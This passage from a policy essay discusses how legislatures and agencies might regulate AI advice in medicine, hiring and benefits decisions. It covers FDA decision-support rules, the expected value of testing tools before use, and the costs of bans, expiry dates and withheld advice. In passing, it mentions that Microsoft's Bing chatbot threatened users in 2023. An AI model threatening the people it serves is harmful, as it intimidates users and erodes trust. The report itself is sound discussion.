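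More generally, an institution would have to reword or withdraw a claim that has no clear meaning. If the claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, the institution would have to find more evidence, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution would have to stop relying on the claim and reconsider past decisions. The assessor could separately authorise a controlled trial, which would solve the problem that Green's procedure has with the Colorado score.

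Mukundan and colleagues, unlike Green, would also require evidence for the alternatives to AI, such as interviews. This is fairer, but it would be a lot of work for an employer that has never tested its interviews. Mukundan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that validity cases lead to better decisions, and that producing more documents would not show it.

### How the FDA treats decision-support software

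American medicine already has a system for deciding which advice needs official review. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from this requirement.

According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four conditions to escape device regulation:

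- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that looks for cancer in mammograms or for growths in a colonoscopy video is therefore a device. A program that reads a patient's record and lists treatments recommended in published guidelines can avoid review if it shows the doctor which guidelines it used and how the patient fits them. The FDA also wants makers to describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and to design it to point out missing patient information.

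The doctor also needs enough time to check. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid review, but the FDA says one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot. The FDA's stated reason is that it expects automation bias to be worse when a decision is urgent.

The FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid review, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives a single risk score can also qualify. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical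 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

The old preference for several options was meant to leave the choice to the doctor, but it may not have made patients safer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were most likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes when they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses. The way the FDA made the change is easier to criticise. It did not ask for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for a change of this size. The National Law Review points out that the FDA had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier.

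A bigger weakness is that the conditions concern whether doctors could check the advice, not whether they do. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had the time and training to check, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. When asked what user testing would demonstrate this, he said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might ask a company for such evidence.

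In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates each tool on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The higher a tool is rated, the more evidence its maker would need. The paper does not change any policy, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

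The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health-care providers want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. That would put the burden of proof on whoever has the most information. But a developer can test its model without knowing how a particular hospital's tired doctors will use it, so the hospital would still have to supply some of the evidence.

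A legislature could adapt the FDA's approach for use with hiring software. Software that ranks applicants and shows the manager which parts of each work sample led to the ranking might need no approval. Software that scores applicants' facial expressions in a video interview would need it, because the manager has no practical way to check the score. But exempting the first product would be a mistake if trials showed that managers rarely looked at the work samples.

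### What a test is worth

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. There is a 60% chance that AI help would yield 200 more correct decisions a year and a 40% chance that it would yield 300 fewer. The expected gain from letting staff use it freely is:

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 300 = 0

A ban also has an expected gain of zero, so on these numbers the agency has no reason to prefer either. But if a test first shows which possibility is true, the agency can adopt the AI only if it helps:

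0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120

The test is therefore worth 120 correct decisions a year. Its value depends on how uncertain the agency was to begin with.

| Chance that AI helps | Free use | Ban | Test first | Gain from testing over the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −150 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 150 | 0 | 180 | 30 |

Testing is most useful when unrestricted use and a ban look equally good. If the AI will almost certainly help, a test is unlikely to change the agency's decision.

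These figures don't account for delay. Suppose the agency would use the tool for five years, but the test takes up the first year, when nobody has the AI. At 60% odds, testing yields 4 × 120 = 480 correct decisions, compared with none from free use. At 90% odds, testing yields 4 × 180 = 720, while free use yields 5 × 150 = 750, or 30 more. At those odds, the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than ten months. The limit is shorter for a model that the agency expects to replace in two years.

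The agency could avoid most of this loss by giving the AI to half its staff during the test. If the AI has a 90% chance of being helpful, the agency would expect 75 more correct decisions in the first year and 720 in the next four. The total of 795 is higher than for either waiting or free use. But if the AI turns out to be harmful, claimants will have suffered 150 extra mistakes during the test.

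Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agency can undo the mistakes. It can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, with interest, but it cannot give back months in jail. If legislators count each of the 300 lost decisions double because the harm is permanent, free use at 60% odds has an expected value of −120 a year, while testing before any real use is still worth 120. The same reasoning counts against waiting when the irreversible mistakes are the ones people make without AI, such as missed cancers.

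The agency also has to be able to drop a tool it has adopted. Allowing AI until someone shows harm would be almost as good as testing if a year of ordinary use revealed whether a tool was harmful and the agency then stopped using it if it was. Both assumptions are doubtful, because ordinary use provides no comparison group, and Dane County kept its bail score even after a trial found no benefit. If the agency had only a 50% chance of dropping a harmful tool after the first year, free use at 60% odds would yield 240 correct decisions over five years instead of 480.

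Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the AI helps or harms, its value falls from 120 to 72. If it is right only half the time, it is worth nothing. A trial of the software alone could be nearly worthless if it does not predict how well people decide when using it.

A small employer could rarely justify its own test. With the same percentages, an employer that makes 50 hiring decisions a year would get 0.6 more of them right. Testing makes sense only if many employers share the result, which is a reason to require the company that sells the software to test it, or to have a regulator pay for the trial.

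### When demands for evidence block a rule

Casper and colleagues worry that politicians who insist on evidence before they regulate may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Industries have taken advantage of demands for evidence before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

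A serious objection to allowing AI help until someone shows harm is that the evidence may be unavailable. A rejected applicant who does not know that a manager used a score cannot provide evidence that the score was unfair, and neither can an employer that keeps no records. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation's first task is to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

People who ask for evidence can accept much of this. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. A duty to keep records or run a trial commits a government to far less than a ban does. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

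The objection is also strongest for disasters that have not happened yet, such as AI helping to cause mass casualties, because nobody can run a trial of them. But an agency can measure within a year or so whether its staff refuse more valid claims when they use an AI, so for that kind of harm a legislature does not have to choose between speculating and waiting indefinitely.

A ban can also keep people from gathering evidence. If every court in a country bars risk scores, no court there can test whether a better score would help. Anyone who favors rules that produce evidence therefore has reason to let researchers run controlled trials of AI help that the law otherwise forbids.

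### The cost and failure of each form

After choosing a default, a legislature still has to choose the form of the rule. The main options involve different trade-offs and fail in different ways.

| Rule | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | People lose any benefit of the AI. | Staff use AI secretly. |
| No AI at one stage | Staff do that stage more slowly, and perhaps worse. | The AI influences the decision at another stage. |
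| Human view first | Every case takes longer. | People record a token view, or cling to a mistake. |
| Approval after testing | Someone pays for a trial, and users wait. | The software, its users or the cases change after the test. |
| Expiry date | Someone has to review the rule or approval regularly. | Officials renew it without looking at new evidence. |
| Help withheld case by case | Designers must learn where advice does harm. | The software is confident when it is wrong. |

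A ban is the simplest rule to write, and it makes most sense when the harm would be severe and permanent. Restricting AI at only one stage of a decision keeps more of AI's benefits, but the rule is easier to get around. If an employer barred AI from judging interviews but let it summarise them, a manager might still infer a judgment of each applicant from the details the AI included.

Requiring people to record their own view before seeing the AI's takes time even when the AI would have made no difference. If this adds ten minutes to each of 10,000 decisions a year, it takes about 1,670 hours, which is most of a full-time job. The agency can learn from these records how often the AI changes people's minds. It could get much of that information in a tenth of the time by applying the requirement to a random tenth of cases, though it would then protect independent thought only in those cases.

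Approval based on testing goes out of date, so the validity case requires a new assessment when the model, the people it is used on, or the way staff use it changes. A fixed expiry date is cruder, but it works even if nobody notices or admits a change. The EU's AI Act does nearly the opposite by exempting designs that were on sale before its deadline.

A legislature can put an expiry date on a ban as well. Suppose it bans the benefits agency's AI when there is a 60% chance that the AI helps, and the ban is expected to make no difference to the number of correct decisions. If a better model raises that chance to 90%, the same ban is expected to result in 150 fewer correct decisions a year, but without an expiry date nobody has to reconsider it. If the ban lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, its supporters have to show that it is still needed. An expiry date would not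 suit a ban that rests on moral grounds.

The last option in the table is what Bhatt and Sargeant call algorithmic resignation. The organisation builds limits into the software so that it gives advice in some cases and leaves people to decide alone in others. It might give no advice when a case is unlike those in its training data or when its confidence is below a set level. The limits could also depend on the user or the task. For example, the software might help junior doctors more than senior ones, or a law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

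This could save much of the benefit that a ban would lose. Suppose the agency's AI adds 200 correct decisions among 8,000 routine claims but loses 500 among 2,000 unusual ones, for a net loss of 300. If the software withholds its advice on every unusual claim, the agency keeps the gain of 200. If the harm is spread evenly across the unusual claims, the agency still gains 100 when the software recognises only 80% of them, and breaks even at 60%.

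But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and the software will then give advice when it should not. Staff may also draw conclusions from the lack of advice, for example by treating every claim without a recommendation as suspicious. And a company that sells software has a commercial reason to let it give advice as often as possible. A regulator that relied on this approach would need trial results for the cases just above the cut-off, where the software still gives advice but is most likely to mislead.
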